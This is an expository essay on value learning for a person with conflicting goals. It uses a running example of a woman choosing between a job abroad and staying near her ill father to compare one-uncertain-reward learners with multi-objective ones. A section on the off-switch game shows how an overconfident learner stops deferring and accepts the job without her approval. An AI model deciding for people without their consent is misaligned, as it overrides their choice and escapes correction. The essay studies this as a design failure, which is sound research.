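# Modeling a divided person: uncertainty over one true reward, or several objectives held at once

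## What does it mean to learn the values of a person who is torn?

People want machines to act for them, but they can rarely write down in full what they want. Value learning is a branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to address this problem. A *value learner* is an AI system that infers what a person values from choices, answers or other behavior, and acts on the result. Most such systems represent those values as a *reward function*, a rule that gives each outcome a number for how good it is. They choose the actions they predict will produce the most reward.

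Researchers usually assume that a person has a single such ranking of outcomes, even if nobody has written it out. That assumption may not fit a *divided person*, someone with two or more attitudes that favor incompatible options. Such a person may answer the same question differently on different days, or decline to answer, and the designer of a value learner has to decide what this behavior is evidence of. One side may be the person's real view, which the learner has yet to identify, or both sides may be.

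### From answers to a reward

A system can learn a reward function from behavior in several ways. In inverse reinforcement learning, it observes an expert and searches for a reward function that would explain the expert's behavior. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) traces this method to Russell in 1998 and to Ng and colleagues in 2000. Chatbot developers commonly use pairwise comparisons, in which a person repeatedly sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one.

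A pick is not a number, so the learner needs a formula that links the two. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, trace it to Zermelo in 1929 and to Bradley and Terry in 1952. It gives every option $i$ a utility $u_i$ and sets the probability that the person picks $i$ over $j$ at

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{u_i}}{e^{u_i}+e^{u_j}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(u_i-u_j)}}$$

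The probability of each choice depends only on the gap between the two utilities. With no gap, the person picks each option half the time; a gap of 1 gives the better option 73 percent of the picks, and a gap of 3 gives it 95 percent. The learner looks for the utilities that make the recorded picks most probable. If someone takes one option over another in seven of ten comparisons, the best-fitting gap is ln(7/3), or about 0.85. Adding 100 to every utility would fit just as well. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) notes that, in general, no unique reward function fits the data best until someone fixes the reward of a reference action.

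For a chatbot, a neural network replaces the list of utilities. It takes a question and a candidate answer and outputs a reward, and developers adjust it until the gaps between rewards match people's choices. It can then score answers that nobody has compared. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes a closely related formula with an extra parameter, β, for how reliably people choose what is best by their own standards. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows the probability that they choose the best option approaches 1.

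These formulas can barely represent hesitation. If a person splits her answers evenly between two options, the fit produces equal utilities or a low β, whatever the reason for the split. The fitted utilities also always put the options in a single consistent order. As Fang and colleagues note, no set of Bradley–Terry utilities can reproduce a rock-paper-scissors pattern of preferences. A fitted reward therefore doesn't prove that the person had one to begin with, because the procedure would have returned one anyway.

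### Maya's two scores

Suppose Maya has been offered a job abroad, and her father is in poor health at home. She has scored four options by what each would do for her career and for her family.

| Option | Career | Family |
|---|---|---|
| Go abroad | 10 | 0 |
| Stay near her father | 0 | 10 |
| Halfway | 4 | 4 |
| Go-plus | 11 | 1 |

Halfway is a lesser job in a city a few hours from her father by train. Go-plus is the post abroad with slightly better terms, such as a raise and a paid flight home each year.

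Maya's dilemma closely resembles that of Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who could not decide between joining the Free French forces and staying with his elderly mother. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, points out that the choice would not have been easy even with exact forecasts of how much the student would contribute and how his mother would fare. The difficulty for him, as for Maya, was how to weigh two very different goods.

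An option like Go-plus allows what philosophers call the small-improvement test. Suppose Maya prefers neither going nor staying. If the two were exactly equal for her, any improvement to going would make her prefer it, so she would choose Go-plus over staying. If she still hesitates, going and staying were not equal. Her state is then one of *incomparability*, in which a person neither prefers one of two options nor finds them equally good. (Wang uses the word incommensurability.) The test rules out a tie, but it is less clear that it rules out ignorance, because someone who does not yet know which of two rankings is hers might also keep hesitating when offered a paid flight.

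That leaves two ways to read her hesitation. On the *one-reward reading*, Maya has a single true ranking, but nobody knows yet which it is. It could be the career column, the family column or some fixed blend. The learner gives each candidate a probability and revises the probabilities as answers come in. *Combining Reward Information from Multiple Sources* (2021) is a clear example of this view. It considers what an agent should believe about the true reward when two methods of inferring it disagree, and argues that at least one of the methods must be confidently wrong. In Maya's case, this means that either her career-minded answers or her family-minded ones misstate what she wants.

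In the standard *assistance game*, a human and a robot share one utility function, which only the human knows and the robot must learn from her behavior. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) start from this setup in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*. Maya doesn't fit it, because she doesn't know her true ranking either. But she could still have one true reward. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, recall that Cyert and DeGroot in the 1970s treated a person's own values as an unknown quantity that the person estimates from evidence. On this view, Maya and her value learner would be trying to estimate the same thing.

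On the *several-objectives reading*, both columns are Maya's own objectives, and no further fact determines which one counts. Flanigan and Si (2026) formalize this idea in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*. In their model, a person judges by several priorities, each with its own authority, and the evidence for one option stays separate from the evidence for the other. An objective's *weight* is its share when several objectives are combined into one number. If Maya's two objectives have equal weight, her career contributes 5 points in favor of going and her family contributes 5 points in favor of staying. When she chooses between two equally good seats on the plane, she has little reason to pick either. The difference is zero in both choices, but the total is 10 in the first and close to 0 in the second. Flanigan and Si call the high-total case conflict and the low-total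 case indifference. They illustrate conflict with a runaway trolley that will hit either your mother or 1,000 strangers, and indifference with one that will hit either an old sandwich or a plastic bag.

The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference in points, so it predicts a coin flip for both the job and the seat. Flanigan and Si show that it is a special case of their model in which indecision is treated as noise between decisive answers. Their model can also account for the small-improvement test. Go-plus beats staying by 5.5 points to 4.5, a lead of 1 out of a total of 10. If Maya needs a lead of more than a tenth of the total to decide, she is still in conflict.

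The two readings are easy to confuse because they can give the same score. Going abroad gets an expected 5 points if there is a probability of one half that career is Maya's true reward, and it also gets 5 points if career has a weight of one half. But the probability describes the learner's uncertainty, so if one column is the true one, enough good evidence should push it toward 0 or 1. The weight describes Maya herself, and more evidence might only confirm that it is one half.

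The philosopher Isaac Levi made a similar distinction in 1990. As London and Mohseni summarize him, people can be uncertain about their values either because they have not had time to reconcile them or because no unique trade-off between them exists. London and Mohseni add the case of someone who could make a trade-off but thinks it wrong to do so, as Kantians think it wrong to put a price on a person. Maya may feel that even weighing her father's care against a salary would be failing him.

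### Careless answers and changed minds

People also change their answers for reasons other than being torn. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (Benavoli and Azzimonti, 2024) builds separate models for random noise, limited discernment and conflicting utilities. Noise covers careless errors, as when Maya misreads the question or taps the wrong button and would take the answer back if someone showed it to her. Limited discernment matters when two options are so close in value that she cannot tell them apart, like two apartments abroad with nearly the same rent and commute. Neither fits her main dilemma, because the options there differ widely on both scores and she clearly sees the difference.

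These distinctions are harder to see when a person is forced to choose. Benavoli and colleagues model a fully rational person with two utilities who must pick between options she finds incomparable, and who weighs the utilities a little differently each time. They prove that she looks error-prone to a robot that assumes she has a single utility. In their game, a robot that is certain of her utility and wrongly treats her as error-prone never does best by letting her decide.

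Maya is torn because she feels both pulls at the same time. Suppose instead that she answers "go" five times in March and "stay" five times in September, after a summer of nursing her father has changed what she cares about. The even split gives a Bradley–Terry gap of zero, even though she had one clear ranking in each month. Statisticians can handle this kind of change with utilities that vary over time, an extension that Fang and colleagues describe. Many value learners don't allow for it. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* lists several earlier methods that model human uncertainty or error, all of which assume that the person's way of choosing stays fixed.

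### Divided about whom to become

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) assumes that people hold several layers of preference at once and that one layer can undermine another, as when a parent works longer hours to support a family and has less and less time to spend with them. Some preferences are about the person's own values, and these can conflict with the preferences the person has now or expects to have later. The online essay *Learning (meta-)preferences* describes people who are prejudiced and wish they were not, and young people who do not want the preferences they should expect to have when they are old.

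Maya has such attitudes about ambition. She would like to become more ambitious, because she suspects that duty at home has been an excuse. She also fears it, because she has watched ambitious colleagues stop calling their parents. A few years in the job abroad might well shift her weight on career from 0.5 to 0.7, and by her new weights, going would score 7 and staying 3. She cannot decide whether that shift would be growth or loss.

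Both readings apply here, as they did to the job. Maya may truly endorse one direction of development that she has not yet identified, in which case a learner can treat the opposing feeling as a bias to see past. Or she may hold both attitudes, in which case neither is a bias obscuring the other.

*Learning (meta-)preferences* proposes that higher-order preferences should take precedence over lower-order ones, and that something counts as a bias only if the person regards it as one. This works for the reluctant bigot, whose higher-order wish is undivided. It doesn't settle how to treat Maya's ambition, which she both endorses and disowns. Appealing to a still higher level might help. In the essay's example, a third-order concern for imagination partly overrules a second-order wish to stop procrastinating. But Maya could be split at that level too, and the essay stops after a few levels, noting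 that continuing indefinitely may raise problems of convergence.

### Is there one true reward to find?

Some authors doubt that a torn person has one true reward to detect. *The Specification Trap* (2025) draws on Isaiah Berlin, who argued that values such as liberty, equality and loyalty often share no common measure, and that this is due to the values themselves, not human ignorance. If Berlin was right, no consistent utility function can represent human values completely. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues agree that a single number cannot represent values that lack a common measure, and they cite experiments from 2019 and 2023 as evidence that real people hold such values. They add that people often construct a preference from their reasons at the moment of choice, so there may be no finished ranking to uncover beforehand. *Learning (meta-)preferences* raises a concern about method. When what people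 say they want conflicts with what they do, a learner that assumes humans know their true reward could take either as the truth, and nothing in its design favors one over the other.

These arguments are good reasons not to assume a true reward in every case, but they do not show that Maya lacks one. Berlin's claim is about values in general, and the experiments establish only that some people have some gaps. A minority of philosophers, whom Wang calls epistemicists and disagrees with, hold that hard choices are hard only because people do not know which option is better. Another reason for caution, from London and Mohseni, is that some dilemmas disappear when a person describes the options in more detail. In their example, an arborist and a baker quarrel over a rare orange until they notice that one wants the seeds and the other the rind. Similarly, "go abroad" might include a two-year contract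 that Maya could accept with a clear conscience.

Giving up the single reward doesn't make the decision for her either, and she still has to reply to the employer abroad. *The Specification Trap* calls it a real improvement when a system keeps several objectives and accepts that some outcomes are incomparable, but adds that such methods only defer weighing one value against another.

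## How does a learner with one true reward in mind treat the conflict?

Suppose the designers of Maya's value learner adopt the one-reward reading. The standard setting for such a learner is the assistance game, in which the human and the learner share a reward that only the human knows. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this reward as a random draw from a range of candidates at the start of the game. Both players know the probability of each candidate, and the reward stays the same throughout the game.

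If the robot learns that the human wants coffee in the morning, it should bring her coffee, not want some itself. Because they share a score, she gains by teaching and the robot gains by learning, without anyone programming teaching or learning as a goal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also prove that the robot can play optimally without remembering the game's whole history, using only the current situation and the probabilities it now gives to the candidate rewards.

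Those probabilities are the *posterior over rewards*. The robot updates them by Bayes' rule:

$$P(R_i \mid \text{answer}) = \frac{P(R_i)\,P(\text{answer} \mid R_i)}{\sum_j P(R_j)\,P(\text{answer} \mid R_j)}$$

The learner multiplies each candidate reward's old probability by how likely the answer would be if that candidate were true, then rescales the results to add up to 1. To choose an action, it averages the rewards the candidates give each option, weighting each candidate by its probability, and takes the option with the highest average.

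Suppose the learner has two candidates for Maya's true reward, "career" and "family", and considers them equally likely. Going and staying then each have an expected reward of 5, as before, and Halfway has 4. This leaves out Go-plus, which the employer has not yet offered. If the learner had to act without finding out more, it could only choose at random between going and staying.

### What an answer is worth

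If the learner could find out which candidate was right before acting, it would earn 10 either way. Acting now earns 5, so a perfectly reliable answer is worth the difference, 5 points. An answer that is wrong 5 percent of the time leaves the learner 95 percent sure of one candidate, with an expected reward of 9.5, so it is worth 4.5.

In this scheme, a free answer never has negative value as long as the question leaves the options and their rewards unchanged, because the learner can ignore the answer and do what it would have done anyway. Real questions, however, take the user's time. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that takes this into account. It uses a language model to propose several readings of a request, simulates how a user would reply to a question under each reading, and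 asks only if the expected gain in reward outweighs the time the question takes. A question chosen only for information gain, the expected reduction in uncertainty, might teach the assistant a lot without changing what it should do.

In one test, the assistant worked on cooking tasks in a simulated household, where users had hidden preferences such as non-dairy milk. Given examples of other users, it satisfied 56 to 59 percent of the preferences. A model that other researchers had fine-tuned to ask questions satisfied 44 percent and asked about five times as many questions. In a second test, on ambiguous factual questions, the assistant asked less when users could correct its answer afterwards, because it could also learn from a correction. In both tests, a simulated user replied according to a fixed intent or list of preferences, so neither test included a user who was torn between goals.

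The assistant looks only one question ahead, a limitation that Nguyen-Hien and colleagues acknowledge. This would matter a great deal with Maya. Suppose she answers "go" once, which raises the learner's probability for career to 95 percent. A second "go" would raise it further, while a "stay" would return it to even odds, where going is still as good as staying. Neither reply would make staying the better choice, so the second question has no value on its own. The learner would therefore stop asking and accept the job after one answer. If it considered two further questions together, the expected gain would be about 0.4 points, because two "stay" answers could reverse its choice.

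### Ten answers from a coin flip

More cautious designers might have the learner ask Maya "Go or Stay?" ten times over several weeks. She is still torn and each time gives whichever answer is uppermost in her mind, so her answers look to an observer like tosses of a fair coin. The learner still assumes that one of its two candidates is true and that she answers wrongly 5 percent of the time.

Under "career", the answer "go" has a probability of 0.95, and under "family" it has a probability of 0.05. The ratio is 19, so each "go" multiplies the odds on career by 19 and each "stay" divides them by 19. After $g$ answers of "go" and $s$ of "stay", the odds on career are

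$$\frac{P(\text{career})}{P(\text{family})} = 19^{\,g-s}$$

Only the lead of one answer over the other counts. Ten tosses of a coin can come out in 1,024 equally likely orders, which gives the following chances:

| Split of the ten answers | Chance | Odds on the leading side | Learner's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–5 | 252/1,024 (24.6%) | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 6–4 | 420/1,024 (41.0%) | 361 to 1 | 99.7% |
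| 7–3 | 240/1,024 (23.4%) | 130,321 to 1 | 99.999% |
| 8–2 or wider | 112/1,024 (10.9%) | over 47 million to 1 | over 99.99999% |

About a quarter of the time, the answers tie and the learner ends as uncertain as it began. Otherwise, it becomes at least 99.7 percent confident in one of the two sides, at random. We call it *collapse in the model* when the learner becomes confident in one side although the person is still torn.

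Asking more often makes the problem worse. After 100 answers, the chance of a tie falls to about 8 percent and the average lead is about eight answers, which corresponds to odds of 17 billion to 1. The lead can also switch sides, so a learner that is almost certain of "go" in spring may be just as certain of "stay" by autumn.

Bayes' rule only compares the candidates with one another. If Maya had one of these two rewards and a 5 percent error rate, a split as close as 6–4 or 5–5 would occur about once in a thousand times. Both candidates therefore explain a 6–4 split badly, but one explains it 361 times better than the other, and the posterior reflects only that ratio. In *Cellular connectomes as arbiters of local circuit models in the cerebral cortex* (2021), neuroscientists found something similar when they deliberately left the true model of a brain circuit off their list of hypotheses.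 The probability concentrated on one or two of the remaining models, probably the ones most like the missing model. Neither of Maya's candidates is closer to the truth than the other, so chance determines which one gets most of the probability.

Designers could check whether the fitted model reproduces the patterns in the data, a standard precaution that *The FDA's adoption of Bayesian methodology* (2026) recommends for clinical trials. A 6–4 split would fail that check. Designers could also assume a higher error rate. At 40 percent, each answer multiplies the odds by only 1.5, and a 6–4 split leaves the learner 69 percent sure. But the learner would be slow to learn from people who know what they want, and after 100 answers a lead of eight would still make it 96 percent sure. If it estimated the error rate from Maya's own answers, it would end up near 50 percent and treat all of them as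 noise.

### A confident average

Perhaps the list of candidates was too short. Few people care only about their career or only about their family, so the designers might let the candidates include every blend of the two, with a weight $w$ on career and $1-w$ on family. Going is then worth $10w$ and staying $10(1-w)$. If a full ten-point gap still produces 5 percent errors and smaller gaps produce more, the Bradley–Terry formula becomes

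$$P(\text{go} \mid w) = \frac{1}{1+19^{\,1-2w}}$$

The probability of "go" is 95 percent at $w=1$, 5 percent at $w=0$ and 50 percent at $w=0.5$. Now one candidate, $w=0.5$, fits Maya's answers well. Suppose the learner starts with every weight equally likely and her answers split evenly. After 100 answers, the learner assigns about 95 percent probability to weights between 0.43 and 0.57. After 1,000, the range is 0.48 to 0.52.

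This learner has also become confident, but in an average. It has concluded that going and staying are each worth 5 points to Maya and that she barely minds which she gets. The first learner, at even odds between career and family, gave going, staying and Halfway the same expected rewards of 5, 5 and 4. But it valued a reliable answer at 5 points, because the answer would let it choose an option worth 10 instead of 5. The averaging learner believes both options are worth about 5, so it expects to gain almost nothing from another answer and stops asking. If the employer now offers Go-plus, which scores 6 at equal weights, the learner accepts it for Maya, although by the small-improvement test she may still be hesitating.

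The two learners would behave alike if neither could ask anything. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot that can learn nothing more about the reward does best by treating the average of its candidate rewards as the true one. In their example, a person makes two items by hand, each a paperclip or a staple, and the robot then makes either 50 of each or 90 of one kind. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ to her and a staple $1-\theta$, where $\theta$ is between 0 and 1. If she makes two staples and the robot takes this to mean that $\theta$ is below one third, its average for $\theta$ is one sixth, so it makes 90 staples. If she makes one of each, its average is one half, so it makes 50 of each.

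Averaging does no harm there, because someone who makes one of each probably has a use for both, and the mixed batch is a good one. But Maya's mixed option, halfway, is poor. It is worth 4 at every weight, while the better of going and staying is always worth at least 5, so the averaging learner never chooses it. The learner picks going or staying, whichever comes out slightly ahead given her answers.

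### When two sources disagree

Conflicting evidence can also come from different kinds of sources. In *Combining Reward Information from Multiple Sources*, Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof describe Alice, who says she wants avocado toast but almost always eats cake. Learning from her words gives high confidence that she prefers toast, while learning from her choices gives high confidence that she prefers cake. She may have said "toast" to impress her friends, or she may give in to temptation despite wanting to eat better.

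A learner ordinarily combines two pieces of evidence by multiplying their likelihoods. When both methods are confident and they contradict each other, every candidate reward is extremely improbable under at least one of them. Rescaling these tiny numbers gives a posterior whose shape depends on the likelihoods each method assigns to nearly impossible cases, and the authors expect that posterior to be garbage.

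A common simplification treats each source as the true reward plus Gaussian noise. With equal noise and no other information, the posterior is centered halfway between the sources, and its width does not depend on how far apart they are. Suppose a feature's value is 0 according to one source and 10 according to the other, each with a standard deviation of 1. The posterior mean is then 5, with a standard deviation of about 0.7, which practically rules out both original values. As with the blended weights, the learner becomes confident in a value that neither source gave any evidence for.

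Krasheninnikov and colleagues wanted a wider posterior, so their method simulates a collection of behaviors, some produced by pursuing the first reward and the rest by pursuing the second, in randomly chosen proportions. It then fits a single reward to the collection. Repeating this with new proportions gives a range of rewards, from those that lead to the first reward's behavior to those that lead to the second's. The researchers prove that pursuing any reward in this range scores at least as well on the true reward as pursuing the worse of the two original rewards.

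They tried it in a toy kitchen, a small grid where one reward favored cake and the other avocado toast. Both recipes begin with dough. They thought the agent should make the dough and then stop, because going further would use it up for one dish. With their method, one reward overwhelmed the other less often than with the alternatives, although the agent sometimes did nothing. A wide posterior also has a drawback. In another test, both sources also mildly favored pasta, which uses the flour directly. An agent that allowed for errors in both sources saved the flour in case pasta was the best choice, while one that trusted them more made dough, and no method could do both.

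When doubt remains, the paper's solution is for the learner to ask the person. Suppose Alice's assistant has to book one of four flights, ranging from nine hours for $1 to one hour for $9. She says she wants the shortest, but she has usually picked the cheapest. The authors want the posterior to include enough trade-offs between time and money that any of the four could be best, so that the assistant checks with her before booking. That works if Alice knows which trade-off she wants, but if she is torn, her reply could return the learner to the ten-answer problem. The authors also did not test how well their posteriors work for choosing questions.

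### Why uncertainty makes a machine defer

The best argument for assuming one uncertain reward is safety, because a machine that may be wrong about what a person wants has reason to let that person overrule it. If it were sure of its goal, it would have reason to stop people from interfering.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) makes the argument precise. A robot can take an action directly, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait for a human to allow it or switch the robot off. The robot aims to do what is best for her but is unsure whether the action is good or bad. If she always chooses correctly, the robot never loses by waiting, and it strictly gains if it gives some probability to the action being good and some to it being bad.

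For Maya, taking the job is 10 points better than staying if career is her true reward and 10 points worse if family is. At even odds, accepting the job on her behalf has an expected value of 0, the same as staying. If the learner waits for her approval and she knows what she wants, she approves only if career is her true reward, so waiting is worth half of 10, or 5. Asking her and getting a reliable answer is worth the same, because her approval or veto also shows the learner which reward is the true one.

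People make mistakes, though, and Benavoli and colleagues include both errors and learning in the model. In their version, the human first sends the robot a set of preferences. The robot estimates her utility from them and then acts, does nothing or defers to her. Their Proposition 1 covers four cases:

| | She always picks what she values more | She sometimes errs |
|---|---|---|
| Robot certain of her utility | Deferring is as good as the best alternative | Deferring is never optimal |
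| Robot uncertain of her utility | Deferring is always optimal | Deferring is optimal if its expected payoff is at least as high as that of acting or doing nothing |

A robot defers to a fallible human only if it is uncertain about the true reward, and even then it may not. If messages carry a penalty, a robot that is certain of the reward never defers, even to a human who makes no mistakes.

Benavoli and colleagues checked the result in 1,000 simulated runs. Each run generated a random utility function and 30 noisy preferences based on it, and the robot estimated the function in one of four ways. One version kept only one best estimate, as an ordinary neural network does, and it never deferred. The other three kept a probability distribution and differed little in their decisions. The researchers conclude that even a rough account of uncertainty is better than none.

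But every simulated person in those runs had one utility function, and the robot had a correct model of how noise affected her answers. Maya's learner also keeps probabilities, but they don't ensure that it defers to her. After six answers of "go" and four of "stay", it estimates that accepting the job is worth 9.9 points more than staying. It estimates only 9.5 for deferring, because it assumes she would wrongly refuse 5 percent of the time. With these numbers, deferring is no longer the best choice once the learner is more than 95 percent sure. In three-quarters of cases, it would therefore finish its ten questions and decide without her approval. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn in their off-switch paper that an overconfident robot will be difficult to correct and an underconfident one will be ineffective.

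The argument also relies on the human being good at choosing what she wants. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child a big red off switch. If a person's decision to press the switch is unrelated to the value of the action, waiting for that decision is never better than taking the better of two options, acting or doing nothing. The formula treats a torn Maya who approves or refuses at random the same way as the toddler. Most people would still think she should choose where to live, but in this game her say has value only for what it reveals about her reward, unless the designers make deciding for herself part of that reward.

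### Larger games and changing preferences

Until recently, researchers could solve assistance games only in small settings, typically with fewer than 20 possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help build houses in the video game Minecraft, with more than $10^{400}$ possible goals. A neural network predicts which house the player wants and what the player will do next, and the assistant uses those predictions to plan its moves. The assistant built about a quarter of each house and saved a simulated player around 65 of 245 actions. Human players rated its helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, compared with 4.0 for an expert human assistant and 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate one.

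The assistant's success depends on an accurate model of how people behave. Laidlaw and colleagues built their model partly from recordings of five people, who each saw the house they were supposed to build as a transparent blueprint over the game. That setup is reasonable for studying help with building, but the learner is also supposed to help Maya, who has no blueprint.

Even someone with a definite goal can fail to communicate it to the robot. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fisac, 2026) gives an example in which a person and a robot take turns placing blocks to make one of two shapes. At one point, the first shape requires a block at the side, while the second allows a block at the side or on top. The robot assumes that the person simply builds and picks at random between equally good moves. A block at the side is then twice as likely under the first shape as under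 the second, so seeing one only doubles the robot's odds on the first shape. If the robot began more than two-thirds sure of the second shape, it will still favor the second, and a person who wants the first has no move that will stop the robot from building the second.

Lazarski and Fisac's solution is a robot that treats moves as deliberate hints. A person who wanted the second shape could have put the block on top, so the robot takes a block at the side as a sign of the first. For games in which every goal can have its own distinguishing move, they prove that one round of this reasoning gives an optimal strategy, whatever the robot's initial beliefs. This reasoning works because the person knows the goal and can signal it. If the person were torn, the same robot would read a passing impulse as a deliberate message and could settle on one side after a single move.

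Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, allow the human's preference to change from one round to the next. They give the first efficient learning methods with a proven guarantee for repeated assistance games. Over many rounds, the average reward of the human and assistant approaches at least $1-1/e$, or about 63 percent, of what the best fixed pair of strategies, chosen in hindsight, would have earned. They also prove that no efficient method can guarantee a larger share unless a widely held assumption in complexity theory is false.

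However, the model requires the whole sequence of preferences to be fixed before play begins. It can represent someone who wants to go in March and to stay in September, provided she knows her preference each time, but not someone who changes her mind because of what the assistant asked her. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues show that if preferences can depend on earlier rounds, there are fundamental limits on what any method can learn.

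None of these games has a human with two rewards at once, and the closest alternative is a game with several humans. In *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) study a robot that serves several people with different payoffs and tries to maximize the total, and they examine when those people have an incentive to mislead it. A designer could treat Maya as two such people, one who cares about her career and one who cares about her family. Going and staying would then each total 10 and Halfway would total 8, the same ranking as the averaging learner's, so the robot would still have to choose between two clients who are both Maya.

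## How does a learner keep several objectives, and when does it act differently?

The robot with two clients added their scores together, so the total no longer showed what each client got. A learner built on the several-objectives reading keeps the scores separate by giving each outcome a *vector reward*, a list with one number for each of the person's objectives. Listing the career score first and then the family score, going abroad is worth (10, 0), staying (0, 10) and Halfway (4, 4).

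When each option has a list of scores instead of one, the options often can't be put in a single order. Going, for example, beats staying on the first score and loses on the second. The learner can still rule out an option that is worse however much each objective counts. An option is *Pareto-optimal* when no other is at least as good on every objective and better on one. Going, staying and Halfway are all Pareto-optimal. If the employer offers Go-plus, at (11, 1), plain going no longer is, because Go-plus is better on both scores. But Go-plus still doesn't beat staying on both scores, so the vector is consistent with Maya hesitating even after the offer improves.

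### A list of plans instead of one

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to act in ways that bring it reward. What it learns is a *policy*, a rule for what to do in each situation. With a single reward, it looks for one best policy. With a vector reward, there may be many candidates for the best, and something has to choose among them. *Scalarization* is any rule that turns a vector reward into a single number. The linear kind multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results:

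$$u = w \times \text{career} + (1-w) \times \text{family}$$

Any other rule is non-linear, such as one that takes the lower of the two scores.

Designers who know a person's rule, and expect it to stay the same, can apply it at the start and train a single policy. If they don't know the rule, *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) recommends computing a set that contains a best policy for every rule the person might have. The person can then pick from the set. Its example is a commuter who usually balances cost against speed but sometimes has an important meeting. With a set of policies ready, the planner can switch at once without replanning.

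The size of the set depends on which rules the designers consider possible. If Maya's rule could be any rule that favors more of each objective, the set has to include all three of her original options. If her rule must be linear, going and staying are enough. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) observes that the smaller, linear set is often sufficient, but using it here would exclude Halfway before Maya saw it.

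Hayes and colleagues also object to the common alternative, in which engineers guess at a single combined reward, watch how the system behaves and adjust the numbers until the behavior looks acceptable. The engineers see only a few of the possible trade-offs, and they end up making a decision that belongs to someone else. A single number also makes it hard to explain a decision afterwards. If a robot smashes a vase, it might report only that swerving would have scored 3.451 points less. With separate objectives, it could report that swerving would have saved the vase but raised the chance of hitting the family dog by 0.5 percent. The robot's owner could then dispute the estimate or the trade-off.

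### Where the two designs agree

If the options are fixed and the learner can't ask questions, the one-reward learner's average is the linear formula with its probability for "career" in place of $w$. At even odds and equal weights, both learners rank going and staying equally, ahead of Halfway, so an observer who saw only their choices could not tell them apart.

A multi-objective problem with known linear weights reduces to one with a single reward, even when outcomes are uncertain. This is because, as *AETDICE* (2026) notes, a linear rule gives the same result whether the learner applies it before or after averaging over possible outcomes.

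The same sum appears in work on moral theories. Ecoffet and Lehman (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, consider an agent that is unsure which theory of ethics is right. If the theories' scores for actions share a common scale, the agent can weight each score by its degree of belief in that theory and add the results. They warn that the sum is sensitive to scale. If one theory's scores are in whole units and another's are in millionths, the second gets far too much influence. Maya's learner runs the same risk under either reading, since someone had to decide that 10 points of career count as much as 10 points of family.

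### An answer that changes nothing

The designs lead to different behavior when the learner can ask questions. Suppose it asks Maya which matters, career or family, and she says "career". If the one-reward learner trusts her reply completely, it gains 5 points, as before.

Now suppose that both attitudes keep equal weight, whatever she says. She reports one of them in her answer, but the other still counts for half. Going and staying are still worth 5 each, so the learner gains 0 from an answer that favors one attitude.

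This changes what each learner would give up to hear from her. Suppose that waiting for her reply would make Maya lose a good apartment, worth 3 points whichever way she decides. The one-reward learner waits, because 10 minus 3 is more than 5. The vector learner with equal linear weights doesn't wait, and picks going or staying at random. Few people would want an assistant to make such a decision without asking them, so designers who use the vector learner need a reason for it to ask other than a gain in points.

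The 0 applies only to questions about which side wins. A learner that doesn't know Maya's weights can gain from learning them. Say her weight on career is either 0.3 or 0.7, with even odds. Going and staying then each have an expected value of 5, but a learner that knew the weight could choose an option worth 7, so learning the weight is worth 2. The learner can also gain from learning facts, such as whether her father's condition is likely to improve.

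With linear weights fixed at one half, the vector learner acts just like the averaging learner of the previous section. But the vector learner still has both columns, so it can apply a rule other than a weighted sum.

### The compromise that no weighting picks

Such a rule matters for Halfway because no weights on career and family would select it. If Maya's options are plotted with career on one axis and family on the other, the straight line from going to staying passes through (5, 5), and Halfway, at (4, 4), lies between that line and the origin. For any weights, either going or staying scores at least as high as every point on the line, and higher than Halfway. If Halfway were worth (6, 6), equal weights would select it.

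This limit applies to linear weighting in general. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) point out in *Scalar reward is not enough* that no linear weighting favors the Pareto-optimal solutions that lie where the curve of best trade-offs bends inward.

Shah and Jeewa (2025), in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, measured the effect in a standard test. A submarine searches for treasure, and the more valuable treasures are farther away, so it has to trade value against time. The test has ten Pareto-optimal solutions, which form a curve that bends inward. Training with 11 different linear weightings found only two of the ten, one at each end of the curve. Chebyshev scalarization, a non-linear rule, found three. Pareto Q-learning, which keeps a set of undominated solutions as it learns, found nine.

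The non-linear rule was not always better. In a second test with three objectives, the linear weightings found more solutions than the Chebyshev rule, and the two methods found different solutions. Pareto Q-learning could not handle a problem of that size.

The simplest rule that picks Halfway is *maximin*, which scores each option by the objective it serves worse and chooses the option with the highest score. Going and staying each score 0, and Halfway scores 4. Go-plus would score 1, so maximin would still choose Halfway.

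Chebyshev scalarization also picks Halfway for some weights. It multiplies an option's shortfall from the best available score on each objective by that objective's weight, then selects the option whose largest weighted shortfall is smallest. At equal weights, going falls short by 10 on family, for a weighted shortfall of 5, while Halfway falls short by 6 on both objectives, for a weighted shortfall of 3. Leaving out Go-plus, this rule selects Halfway for any weight on career between 0.375 and 0.625. Outside that range, the person still gets her favorite.

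### Judging outcomes or averages

The learner could, however, toss a fair coin and send Maya abroad on heads. Her expected scores for career and family would then be (5, 5), which is higher than Halfway on both objectives.

Whether the toss really is better depends on when the learner applies its rule. It can average the outcomes first and then take the worse-served objective, or it can score each outcome by its worse-served objective and then average:

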